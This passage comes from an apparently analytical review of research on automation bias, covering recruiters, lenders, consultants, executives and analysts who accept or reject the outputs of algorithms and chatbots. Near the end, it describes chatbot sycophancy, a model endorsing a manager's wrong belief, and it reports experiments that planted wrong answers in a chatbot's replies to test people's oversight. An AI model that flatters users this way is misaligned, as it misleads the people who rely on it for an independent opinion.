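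Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite research in which people were more averse to algorithms when outcomes were uncertain or the task seemed subjective. They also cite a later paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in which people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its output, even slightly. This suggests that the small adjustments in Fildes and Goodwin's companies may have some benefit, even though they waste time and can reduce accuracy a little. A planner who is allowed to change a forecast by 2% may be less inclined to reject it.

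Other remedies for aversion can make people trust forecasts too much. Ertel (2025), in *Three Essays on Effects of Predictive Analytics on Planning and Decision-Making*, ran a laboratory experiment on how credible people find an algorithm's sales forecasts. Showing participants a measure of the algorithm's technical skill always made them find its forecasts more credible, even when the forecasts didn't deserve it. Showing them how stable the underlying sales data were worked better, because it helped them match their confidence to the forecasts' accuracy. A company that advertises its system's track record to win over sceptical planners may therefore lead them to accept its forecasts for products with unpredictable sales.

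## Do recruiters, lenders and investment advisers accept scores they should question?

Recruiters and lenders see few of a score's mistakes, and researchers who study their decisions have the same problem. The researchers have therefore used invented applicants, or real people and loans whose outcomes were already recorded.

### A recruiting dashboard with planted errors

Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, asked 93 people to act as HR managers. For each of two jobs, participants had up to ten minutes to choose the best five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that rated each applicant's fit for the job. The researchers planted three mistakes in each set of applicants. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated another because it did not recognise an academic title. The opening screen didn't reveal these mistakes, but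 participants could find them by opening an applicant's details.

One group learned only how the dashboard worked. Another also read that similar systems had made errors and that checking the ratings was essential. A third group read that EU law gives applicants a right not to have a machine alone decide about them, so participants were responsible for the choice and would have to explain it afterwards.

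| Average per participant | Basic instructions | Warning about errors | Reminder of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Correct choices out of 5, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of 5, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Rating of own decisions (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

People who received the warning opened nearly twice as many detail pages on the first job as the group with basic instructions, and on the second they spent about twice as long on the most detailed screens. They did not choose significantly better applicants, but they rated their own decisions significantly higher. Such a warning may therefore make recruiters feel more careful without helping them catch more mistakes.

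The reminder of responsibility had no significant effect on checking or choices, although people who read it reported feeling more responsible. By contrast, accountability helped the students in Skitka's 2000 experiment. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people in any experiment expect someone to judge them, so a reminder has less effect.

The researchers also showed half of the participants a single percentage for each applicant and the other half separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. People with the separate ratings spent longer on the opening screen (181 seconds against 106 on the first job), but they didn't check the details more or choose better. The article's abstract still recommends less aggregated data to reduce automation bias and improve decisions, which goes beyond these results.

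The task may have been too easy to show a benefit, since every group averaged more than four correct choices out of five. About 90% of the participants were full-time students. Nobody chose applicants without the dashboard, so the experiment can't show how many mistakes the dashboard caused. People who checked more chose better (correlations from 0.28 to 0.49 for the detail screens), but this may be because careful people do both.

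### Why a better AI might mean more mistakes

Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that giving recruiters the most accurate AI available can backfire, because a recruiter who trusts the AI has less reason to check it.

In his model, each applicant is either good or bad, and the AI gives a score between 0 and 1. Good applicants tend to score higher than bad ones, and a number called precision sets how well the scores separate the two groups. At a precision of 1, the scores don't separate them at all. The recruiter can rely on the score at no cost, or check the application at a cost and learn for certain whether the applicant is good.

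Suppose half of the applicants are good, a wrong decision costs 1 and a check costs 0.2. The recruiter should check whenever the risk of a wrong decision is above 20%, which means whenever the chance that the applicant is good lies between 20% and 80%. With a precision of *a* and a score of *s*, that chance is:

s^(a−1) ÷ [s^(a−1) + (1 − s)^(a−1)]

At a precision of 2, the chance is simply the score, so the recruiter checks every score between 0.2 and 0.8. That is 60% of applications. At a precision of 3, only scores between one third and two thirds leave enough doubt, and the recruiter checks 26%. The rest of the example follows in the same way:

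| Precision | AI's accuracy alone | Applications checked | Wrong decisions | Total cost per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 75% | 60% | 4.0% | 0.16 |
| 2.5 | 82% | 39% | 4.3% | 0.12 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 26% | 3.7% | 0.09 |
| 5 | 97% | 6% | 1.2% | 0.02 |

When the AI's precision rises from 2 to 2.5, the final decisions get slightly worse. The recruiter leaves 61% of applications unchecked, up from 40%. About 7% of unchecked decisions are wrong, down from 10%, but the increase in unchecked decisions is large enough to raise the total number of errors. Above 2.5, the AI is accurate enough for errors to fall again.

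The total cost falls all the way down the table because the recruiter saves more on checking than they lose through mistakes. The recruiter in this model over-relies on the AI in some cases but is not biased, since checking everything would cost more than it was worth. However, if a bad hire costs the employer far more than it costs the recruiter, the employer would want more checks than the recruiter chooses to make.

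The model depends heavily on the assumption that a check never fails, which is why a useless AI leads to perfect decisions in the top row. Dell'Acqua says he chose this assumption for simplicity, and that the basic tension would remain if checks were only fairly reliable. It also leads to his other theorem, that algorithm aversion makes decisions more accurate. A recruiter who underestimates the AI checks more often, and in the model extra checks can only help. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that this leaves out cases where the AI is better than the person.

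### The experiment with 181 recruiters

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters hired through an online freelancing platform. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications described real people who had taken the OECD's international test of adult skills, so he knew every applicant's maths score, including the scores of those the recruiters rejected. The recruiters earned their normal hourly rate, about $40 on average, and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

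He randomly assigned the recruiters to work with no AI, an AI that was right in about 75% of cases, one that was right in about 85%, or one that always gave the correct answer. The recruiters knew roughly how accurate their AI was. They first judged four applications alone and eight with the AI, learning after each whether they had been right. They then judged the 32 applications that counted towards the results, without feedback. After excluding 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, he had 5,184 decisions to analyse.

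| Group | AI's own accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Recommendations followed | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | – | 20.2 |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75.4% | 53% | 30.2 |
| Better AI | 85% | 74.4% | 74% | 18.8 |
| Correct answers | 100% | 84.8% | 85% | 18.8 |

(Dell’Acqua reports accuracy and time as differences from the group with no AI. The table adds those differences to that group's averages.)

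His main claim is that recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the weaker one. In their interview decisions, the gap is one percentage point and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). He bases the claim on a ten-point scale that combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, where the gap is at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). A recruiter who is right and confident scores higher than one who is right but hesitant, so the scale can show a difference even when the number of correct decisions hardly changes.

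Retellings have made the result sound stronger. Jason Collins's blog post *Human-AI collaboration* (2024) quotes Ethan Mollick's claim in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. The table doesn't support the comparison with no AI. Recruiters with the better AI were about two points more accurate than those working alone, although that difference isn't significant either.

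The model predicts little difference between the two AIs with the costs in the example above. At those costs, an AI that is right 75% of the time has a precision of 2 and recruiters using it would have an error rate of 4.0%. An AI that is right 85% of the time has a precision of about 2.7, and the error rate would be 4.1%. If a check cost 0.1, the better AI would raise the error rate from 1.0% to 1.6%. If a check cost 0.3, the better AI would lower it from 9.0% to 7.1%. Predicting which AI leads to fewer errors therefore requires knowing the cost of a check.

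### Did the better AI make recruiters less careful?

The evidence on time is much stronger. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those with the better one, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Those with the weaker AI didn't click on significantly more sections of the applications.

However, recruiters with the better AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI. It seems more likely that the weaker AI slowed people down than that the better AI made them less attentive. Recruiters with the weaker AI may have needed time to reconcile a doubtful recommendation with their own view. The model doesn't predict this, because in it recruiters work hardest when their AI is useless.

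Collins also points out that the instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" and making "a few mistakes", and the weaker one as performing "well" and making "some mistakes". The recruiters may have responded to those words rather than to the accuracy figures, in which case a company could keep the better AI and describe it more cautiously. He expects a repeat of the experiment to find the difference in time again, but not the difference in accuracy.

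His main objection is that the recruiters lowered the better AI's accuracy. Following it every time would have given them about 85% accuracy instead of 74.4%. With the weaker AI, they did about as well as the AI alone. He concludes that companies should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of the recruiters' errors. Out of 100 applications, the better AI was right on 85 and wrong on 15. Recruiters followed it about 74 times and made about 74 correct decisions, so their overrides must have corrected about 8 of its mistakes and replaced about 18 of its right answers with wrong ones. They accepted roughly 7 of the 15 wrong recommendations, but made more errors by rejecting correct ones (under-reliance).

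For the weaker AI, the same calculation implies that recruiters caught about 24 of its 25 mistakes but rejected about 23 of its 75 correct recommendations. People who get 28 applications in 100 wrong on their own are unlikely to catch almost every mistake, especially as the instructions said that the AI's mistakes came on close calls. The AI may have been less accurate on the 32 scored applications than overall, or the measure of following may not be a simple count of agreement. Either would also affect the count for the better AI, but the finding that recruiters fell well short of the better AI doesn't depend on that count.

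The clearest under-reliance came from recruiters whose AI gave them correct answers. They knew that it had been right more than 99% of the time and had tried it on eight applications with feedback, yet they overruled it in about 15% of cases and were wrong each time.

Experience made recruiters more independent, which helped them with the weaker AI and hurt them when the AI gave the correct answers. With the weaker AI, recruiters who said they had considerable experience gained 3.1 points and the others 0.4. With the correct answers, the experienced recruiters gained 10.9 points and the others 16.8. These subgroups are small, so the first comparison is weak evidence, but both fit the earlier finding that experienced people rely less on advice whatever its quality. The paper's abstract also says that recruiters with the weaker AI learned to work with it and improved, but their advantage over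 recruiters without AI was about the same in the first half of the scored applications (3.3 points) as in the second (3.1).

Collins's conclusion holds for this task because the recruiters had to predict a test score from only a short application. A real hiring decision depends on things the AI may not measure, and applicants can tailor their CVs to suit an algorithm. Companies that want a person to catch such problems still need that person to know when to overrule the AI, and the recruiters in this study mostly did not know when to do so.

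### Loan committees with credit scores

Lenders have used scores for decades, so they are a good group in which to look for uncritical reliance on them. In 2013, the economists Daniel Paravisini and Antoinette Schoar reported a randomised trial at a Colombian bank where committees decide on small-business loan applications. Giving the committees credit scores made them more productive, reduced the need to involve managers, and made lending more profitable.

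Committee members also put in more effort when they only expected a score to become available, whereas one would expect less effort if scores simply replaced their own work. Paravisini and Schoar conclude that scores strengthen people's incentive to use the information they already have, possibly because managers can compare a committee's judgement with the score. But the trial did not plant wrong scores, so it can't show whether the committees would have caught them.

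### Bankers who advise with an AI

For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), Yang, Bauer and colleagues worked with a large German savings bank that was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. They trained an AI on about a million past loans from a lending platform to predict whether a borrower would default, and its predictions were correct 73% of the time.

Twenty-seven experienced bankers each rated the risk of ten loans and said whether a typical customer should invest, first without the AI's risk rating and again after seeing it. They were paid €10 for a correct recommendation in two cases picked at random. The loans had already ended, so the researchers knew which borrowers had defaulted.

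The bankers moved towards the AI's recommendations, but their final recommendation still differed from the AI's in 30% of cases. The advice they produced with the AI was about three points less accurate than the AI's own, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.23). The study had too few bankers to rule out that they made the advice somewhat worse.

The researchers showed the bankers only the AI's risk rating, not its view on whether to invest, to make them think. That may have reduced how readily they agreed. The accuracy comparison also combines the AI's good and bad ratings, so it can't show how often the bankers accepted a rating they should have questioned.

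### Customers who trust the banker

In the second half of the study, Yang and colleagues recruited customers, the people who received the advice, at two branches and analysed the decisions of 130. For each of ten loans, customers had €100 and decided whether to invest, then received advice and decided again. Some customers were paid the actual outcome of one of their decisions, drawn at random.

The researchers randomly credited the advice to an AI, to a banker who had worked with an AI, or to a banker alone. Customers in the two banker groups received identical advice, which fully matched the AI's advice on only four of the ten loans. Those four loans give the fairest comparison. On them, customers' final decisions agreed with the advice 79% of the time when it came from a banker with an AI, and 68% when it came from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, the gap was 15.5 percentage points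 after adjusting for differences in the advice and the customers.

The banker made the advice more persuasive but not measurably better. Customers followed it about as often when they didn't know an AI was involved, so they were probably not reasoning that two advisers are better than one. The effect was clear only for the riskier loans. Yang and colleagues attribute it mainly to the emotional reassurance of a human adviser, which they also tested in an online experiment with 100 people. The customers had received somewhat different descriptions of each adviser, which could have influenced them. The online participants all saw the same advice and accuracy figure, however, and the researchers report consistent results.

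Customers with a banker's advice earned about 45% more on average, because seven of the ten recommendations from each source were right. Yang and colleagues warn that customers could be worse off if the AI were unreliable. A bank that puts an adviser between the AI and the customer as a safeguard relies on the adviser to catch the AI's mistakes. If the adviser misses one, the customer may be more likely to act on it than if it had come straight from the AI.

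### Civil servants and stereotypes

People may also accept a score selectively, when it confirms what they already believe about someone. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human AI interactions in public sector decision making*, tested this with predictions of teachers' performance, a task similar to managers' staff appraisals. Participants saw a prediction that contradicted other evidence, and were told that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert.

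Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. This result is usually reported as evidence of no automation bias, but participants may have given too much weight to both.

A further experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction that matched a stereotype, such as a prediction that a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority would perform poorly. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert again made no significant difference. Decisions may therefore be unfair even when the algorithm's output is neutral, because people question it for some applicants and accept it for others.

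When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants, the pattern disappeared. The study took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities relied on an algorithm that produced discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination and to biased algorithms. This would fit the research on accountability, which *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) considers especially relevant to decision-makers in the public eye, such as elected judges. But the study had no group of civil servants tested before the scandal for comparison, and officials may differ from the public in other ways. Even if the scandal explains the result, most recruiters and loan officers have never been through a public scandal over their software.

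## Do managers and analysts accept wrong answers from generative AI?

Credit scores and applicant ratings answer one narrow question. Generative AI, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text, code or analysis in response to almost any request, usually with reasons. A manager who asks it which market to enter has more to check than a recruiter looking at an applicant's rating, because the mistake could be in the facts, the reasoning or the conclusion.

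### Executives and AI advice before chatbots

Romeo and Conti's review includes an experiment on how senior managers responded to AI advice before chatbots. In *Managerial overreliance on AI-augmented decision-making processes*, Keding and Meissner (2021) gave 150 senior executives a short written scenario about investing in research and development. They argue that AI advice changes what people choose and distorts how they see the outcome.

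Romeo and Conti summarise the result as better decisions and greater confidence. But a project in a written scenario never succeeds or fails, so the experiment can show the quality of the decisions only as the executives judged it.

In a companion study, reported by CIO Dive, Meissner and Keding gave 140 senior executives in the United States a hypothetical business decision and told them to take an AI system's recommendation into account. The executives responded differently to the recommendation and reached different decisions. A company's risk from a bad recommendation may therefore depend on which executive receives it, and an average across all executives would hide this.

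### Consultants and a case built to mislead GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) that included a problem with a known right answer. The researchers randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4 (then OpenAI's most capable model), or with GPT-4 and a short training session.

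On 18 realistic consulting tasks, consultants who used GPT-4 completed about 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that was more than 40% higher in quality.

The researchers also wanted a problem that consultants could solve and GPT-4 could not. Ethan Mollick, a member of the team, wrote in his newsletter One Useful Thing that this was hard to find because the AI was so capable. The team chose a case that would lead the AI to a wrong but convincing answer. Consultants received a spreadsheet of a company's financial data and notes from interviews with its staff, and had to recommend which of its brands had the most potential. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interview notes changed the answer.

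| Group | Right answer | Wrong answer | Extra wrong answers compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84% | 16% | – |
| GPT-4 | 70% | 30% | 14 points |
| GPT-4 and training | 60% | 40% | 24 points |

This is some of the clearest evidence of automation bias in a business task. Every consultant had the interview notes, and most of those without AI used them correctly, so the extra mistakes are hard to blame on missing information or lack of skill. But some consultants may have gone wrong without copying GPT-4's answer, for instance because they spent their time writing prompts instead of reading the notes.

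The experiment measured what happens when the AI is wrong, not how often it is wrong. The researchers had to search for a task that GPT-4 would get wrong, so such tasks are presumably less common in ordinary consulting work than they were in the experiment. But the consultants didn't know whether they had been given one, and they wouldn't know at work either.

The training lasted 30 minutes and covered how to write prompts and what ChatGPT's limitations are. McGlauflin (2023) reports in *Fortune* that BCG attributes the worse results to overconfidence. Better prompts may instead have produced a more polished version of the same wrong answer, which would be harder to doubt. In either case, hearing about the limitations of chatbots in general didn't protect the consultants against a specific, convincing mistake.

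The students in Skitka's cockpit experiment did benefit from training, but their training was about automation bias itself. They also had gauges that plainly contradicted the computer, whereas the consultants had to notice that a few remarks in the interview notes undermined an analysis that looked sensible.

Mollick explains the fall in accuracy by citing Dell'Acqua's recruiters, who he says became lazy and careless when they had a high-quality AI. The time the recruiters spent on each application gives his explanation little support.

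### Forecasting Nvidia's share price

Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, showed nearly 300 managers and executives the recent share price of the chip maker Nvidia and asked them to predict what it would be in a month. Half could then ask ChatGPT questions, and the other half could discuss the shares with their peers.

The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts became less accurate than their initial ones. People who talked to their peers became more cautious, and their forecasts improved.

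The participants suited a study of managers, but the result is hard to generalise because everyone forecast the same company's share price, so which group did better depended heavily on how that price moved. Suppose the shares cost $100 and two executives each forecast $105 for a month later. One consults ChatGPT and raises the forecast to $110, while the other talks to colleagues and lowers it to $102. If the price turns out to be $98, the ChatGPT user is wrong by $12 and the other executive by $4. If it is $115, the ChatGPT user is wrong by $5 and the other executive by $13.

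The choice of company may also have affected the result. According to *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), the researchers chose Nvidia because its price had risen so much on demand for AI chips. A steep rise can lead people, and possibly chatbots, to assume that it will continue. A stock with a steadier price, or a forecast a year ahead, might have given a different result.

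The experiment is weak evidence of automation bias because the executives couldn't have checked ChatGPT's answers for mistakes when nobody yet knew the right answer. The shift in their confidence is more informative because it doesn't depend on what the shares did later. An executive could learn very little from a short conversation that would justify more confidence about a share price one month ahead.

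The experiment also compared consulting ChatGPT with consulting colleagues, not with reconsidering alone. Colleagues don't always make people more cautious. In the companies that Fildes and Goodwin studied, sales and marketing staff encouraged demand planners to be too optimistic. A firm that replaced the chatbot with a meeting could get a similar result if everyone there wanted a high forecast.

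### Reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that was wrong half the time

The largest of these experiments didn't involve business decisions. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people seven puzzles based on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems whose obvious answers are wrong. For example, a laptop and a case cost $110 together, and the laptop costs $100 more than the case. Many people say the case costs $10, but it costs $5.

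Each puzzle appeared next to a chatbot built on GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. Participants could consult it or ignore it, and they typed in their own answers. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the obvious but wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time.

The first of the three experiments had 359 participants in a university laboratory. Those with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer 79.8% of the time.

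That figure covers only the cases in which people consulted the chatbot. They did so on 52.8% of the puzzles for which it had a wrong answer, so they followed a wrong answer on about 42% of those puzzles (0.528 × 0.798).

Even 42% overstates the harm. People with no chatbot got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong, and people whose chatbot was wrong got 68.5% wrong, a difference of about 14 points. Many of those who followed the chatbot would probably have given the same answer alone, because its wrong answer was the one that people tend to think of themselves.

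| Experiment | Right with no chatbot | Right when the chatbot was right | Right when the chatbot was wrong | Loss from a wrong chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 14.3 points |
| Third, no reward | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 11.7 points |
| Third, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 18.7 points |

(In the third experiment, the "no chatbot" figures come from one puzzle per person, placed at random among the others.)

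In the first experiment, a chatbot that was wrong about half the time raised the average score from about 46% to about 51%. A right answer raised scores by 25.2 points and a wrong one lowered them by 14.3. If people had used the chatbot the same way whatever its accuracy, it would therefore have raised the average as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time (14.3 ÷ (25.2 + 14.3)). Real chatbots do far better than that on puzzles like these, so access to one would normally help.

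Confidence rose more than accuracy. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people without it. Those who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident, so a manager can't rely on feeling unsure as a signal to check.

### Hurry, rewards and feedback

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, they got 33% of the puzzles right, compared with 47% for people who had no time limit. But the limit didn't make people who consulted the chatbot more likely to follow its wrong answers, which they did 72% of the time with the limit and 75% of the time without it. The pathologists in Rosbach's experiment also didn't switch to wrong answers more often when a countdown was running.

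Time pressure made it harder for people to benefit from doubting the chatbot. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer but gave a different wrong one in about 7% of cases across all three experiments, and in about 14% of cases under time pressure.

In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned $0.20 and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. When people consulted the chatbot, the share of its wrong answers they rejected rose from 20.0% to 42.3%. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

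Shaw and Nave present this as evidence that rewards and feedback reduce uncritical acceptance, and by their measure it is. However, rewards and feedback also made people much better at solving the puzzles without a chatbot, so they had more right answers to lose when the chatbot was wrong. The last column of the table shows that the loss from a wrong chatbot, compared with having no chatbot, grew from 11.7 to 18.7 points, although a difference of that size could be due to chance.

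Participants received the reward and the feedback together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. A company could easily copy the reward, but immediate feedback is much harder to provide because a planner waits weeks to see whether a forecast was right, and an executive may never find out whether a strategy was the best one.

### Does "cognitive surrender" differ from automation bias?

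Shaw and Nave observed what they call cognitive surrender, in which a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and stops reasoning about the question. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over part of a task, such as a calculation, but keeps thinking about the whole. They see cognitive surrender as a broader dependence on the machine, whereas automation bias covers specific errors of omission and commission.

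The experiments can't really separate people who stopped thinking from people who thought about the problem and still gave the wrong answer. Shaw and Nave counted a case as surrender whenever someone consulted a wrong chatbot and gave its answer, which happened in 73.2% of such cases across the three studies. That would include someone who had already settled on $10 for the laptop case before the chatbot agreed, or someone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing. A recall test like Dijkstra's would better show whether participants had stopped thinking.

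Differences between people fit the idea somewhat better. Participants with more trust in AI followed more wrong answers. Those who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed thinking hard, were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. In the second experiment, 170 of the 485 people used the chatbot at most once, and they did about as well as people who had no chatbot.

Wharton Executive Education (2026), writing for managers, calls the results of the experiments "unambiguous". The word is reasonable for the puzzles, but the participants came from a university laboratory and an online recruitment platform, and they answered seven puzzles in a single session.

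It's hard to guess how a business task would differ. Managers might catch fewer mistakes in a plan to enter a new market than people catch in a puzzle, because the plan has no single right answer that a careful person can check in a minute or two. But managers have a stake in the result and know their own business, and the earlier studies of professionals doing familiar work often found less automation bias.

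### Analysts who check AI-written analyses

Data analysts write code that summarises company records to answer questions such as which customers are most profitable. Generative AI can now write the code and explain the result, so the analyst's job shifts towards checking. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023) reports a study in which researchers watched analysts verify prepared AI-written analyses of realistic questions.

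The analysts often did quick sanity checks, such as whether the figures seemed plausible. They also drew on their knowledge and experience of data analysis, which they often needed just to follow what the AI had done. Some preferred to do the main analysis themselves and use AI only for peripheral work, such as looking for errors or writing reports.

A sanity check catches a result that looks wrong, but many mistakes in data analysis produce results that look fine. Suppose an analyst asks how much the average customer spends. One customer has placed nine orders of €20 and another has placed a single order of €100, so the average customer has spent €140. If the AI averages the ten orders instead, it reports €28, which is the average order value. Both figures are plausible, so only someone who reads the code or redoes the calculation will notice the mistake.

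These mistakes also vary, because the same request can produce a different analysis each time. A planner can learn over months that the company's forecasting software overestimates January sales, but an analyst who finds one mistake in an AI-written analysis learns less about where the next one will be.

This variation is a problem for researchers who want every participant to see the same mistake. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes one solution. The researchers used GPT-4o in advance to write a plan and a draft for each of five office tasks, instructed it to include specific errors in some of the plans, and showed everyone the same versions. They chose errors that an AI could plausibly make, such as misreading what the task required, because participants could spot an absurd one without evaluating the plan.

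AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, give people even more to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people who verified an agent's work. When the screen listed the agent's steps with summaries in between, participants missed small errors that had a large effect on the result. Focusing on the steps gave them useful context but could also give them a reason to trust a wrong result.

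The researchers then built a display that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their decisions were not meaningfully more accurate. Kupfer's participants, who read a warning about the recruiting dashboard, also had higher confidence but similar accuracy. If a company asks its analysts whether a new checking tool helps, they could therefore praise it even if it doesn't help them catch more mistakes.

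### What people say about their own checking

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI as they work with it, participants said their checks depended on the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. They accepted its output more readily when the stakes were low. Under time pressure, they put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI had produced its output.

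Much of this is sensible, since checking a summary of a routine meeting as closely as a contract would waste time. The danger is that people judge the stakes before they know what the mistake is. The wrong average in the customer example might look harmless in a monthly report, but someone could later use it to set the marketing budget.

Participants also described staying busy with the AI without thinking about what it had written. Someone who sends ten follow-up requests may look more careful than someone who sends one, but may only be adjusting the wording. In the study, no single behaviour reliably indicated effective checking, so companies that log how their staff use a chatbot should not treat a long conversation as evidence of a careful review.

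Some participants realised only later that they had stopped checking properly, so surveys can measure how widely people use AI at work but not how often they accept its mistakes. Among the surveys from 2026, Charter questioned 5,002 workers in the United States and Confluent questioned 200 business leaders in the UK. Both rely on self-reports, which proved unreliable with Mosier's pilots. Confluent also sells data software, so it has a commercial interest in how business leaders think about data and AI.

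### The models in these experiments

The models matter because chatbots have improved quickly, and research takes time to publish.

| Experiment | Participants | Task | AI | Known right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keding and Meissner | 150 senior executives | Hypothetical research investment | Adviser in a written scenario | No |
| Dell’Acqua and colleagues | BCG consultants | Business case | GPT-4 | Yes |
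| Parra-Moyano and colleagues | Nearly 300 managers and executives | Nvidia's share price | ChatGPT | Only a month later |
| Shaw and Nave | 1,372 members of the public and laboratory volunteers | Reasoning puzzles | GPT-4o | Yes |

Only the consultants' experiment combined business professionals, a business task and an answer known in advance. It used GPT-4, a model from March 2023, and by October 2026 companies could buy far more capable models. A current model might well solve the case that GPT-4 got wrong. If so, repeating the experiment would require a new case that current models get wrong, and such cases are probably getting harder to build.

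Shaw and Nave's results should stay relevant longer because they controlled when the chatbot gave wrong answers. Their hidden instructions would produce the same wrong answers from a better model, if it followed them. But people's expectations have changed too, and someone who has used a newer chatbot for a year and rarely caught a mistake may trust it more than the participants trusted GPT-4o.

Researchers have tested newer models on management problems without testing managers. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) gave 30 business scenarios to OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2. The models gave better advice and followed the scenario's constraints more closely when a structured process first resolved ambiguities in the request.

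The models also differed in sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Pilots and radiologists didn't have this problem with their tools. An engine gauge, for example, doesn't change its reading to match what the pilot expects. Suppose a manager wrongly believes that customers are leaving because of high prices, and asks a chatbot how large a discount would win them back. A sycophantic model recommends a discount without questioning the belief, so the manager gets what looks like a second opinion but is largely their own with reasons added.

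### Would rarer mistakes make checking better or worse?

Better models make fewer mistakes, but people may then miss a larger share of those that remain. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an argument about how organisations should control AI output, cites research showing that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often. The experiments on monitoring a steadily reliable cockpit aid are consistent with this. Verifying very accurate output can therefore become more expensive.

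A worse checker doesn't necessarily mean worse results, however. Suppose a manager spends five minutes on each of 1,000 AI-written reports, or about 83 hours in total. These are invented figures for three versions of the AI:

| AI | Reports with a serious mistake | Share the manager catches | Mistakes that get through | Hours of checking per mistake caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 100 | 60% | 40 | 1.4 |
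| Slightly better | 80 | 45% | 44 | 2.3 |
| Much better | 10 | 30% | 7 | 28 |

The slightly better AI leads to more mistakes in the final reports than the old one, because the manager's attention falls faster than the AI's error rate. Dell'Acqua's model of recruiters also has a range where a better AI leads to worse decisions. This can't happen after a large improvement, because the much better AI makes only 10 mistakes, so fewer than 40 would get through even if the manager stopped reading.

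The company's losses also depend on how much each mistake costs. If the surviving mistakes in the last row cost on average more than about 5.7 times as much as those in the first row (40 ÷ 7), the company is worse off with the much better AI. This could happen if a strong model's mistakes are persuasive enough to reach the board.

A busy manager who has to spend 28 hours checking to catch one mistake also has good reason to skim, and the company may not notice because most reports are fine. *Flow-by-Flow* cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon, who found that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate. It adds that even a motivated supervisor can review only a limited amount in a day. The experiments in this section don't test these arguments directly, because none compared people using a chatbot that was often wrong with people using one that was rarely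 wrong.

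## What reduces over-reliance on business tools, and what does the law require?

Paying people to check more is expensive, and companies that have just bought software to save time rarely want to do it. Cheaper options are to change what the screen shows, ask people for their own view before they see the recommendation, train them, or decide who is responsible for mistakes. Researchers have focused most on screens that explain a recommendation, on the theory that people who see bad reasons will reject the advice.

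### Written reasons for a verdict

MIT Solve runs competitions for projects that tackle social problems. In 2025 it received more than 2,900 applications. Screening them by hand would have taken over 190 hours, or about four minutes each, according to MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows*. An AI screening tool halved that time.

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, tested how an AI's verdicts affect the decisions of people screening proposals. They had 228 people make 3,002 screening decisions on 48 proposals. One group worked without AI, another saw the AI's verdict, and a third saw the verdict with written reasons.

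People made better decisions with AI recommendations than without them, whether or not the AI gave reasons. Giving reasons made people more likely to follow the recommendations but did not improve their decisions further. The AI influenced people most when it recommended rejection.

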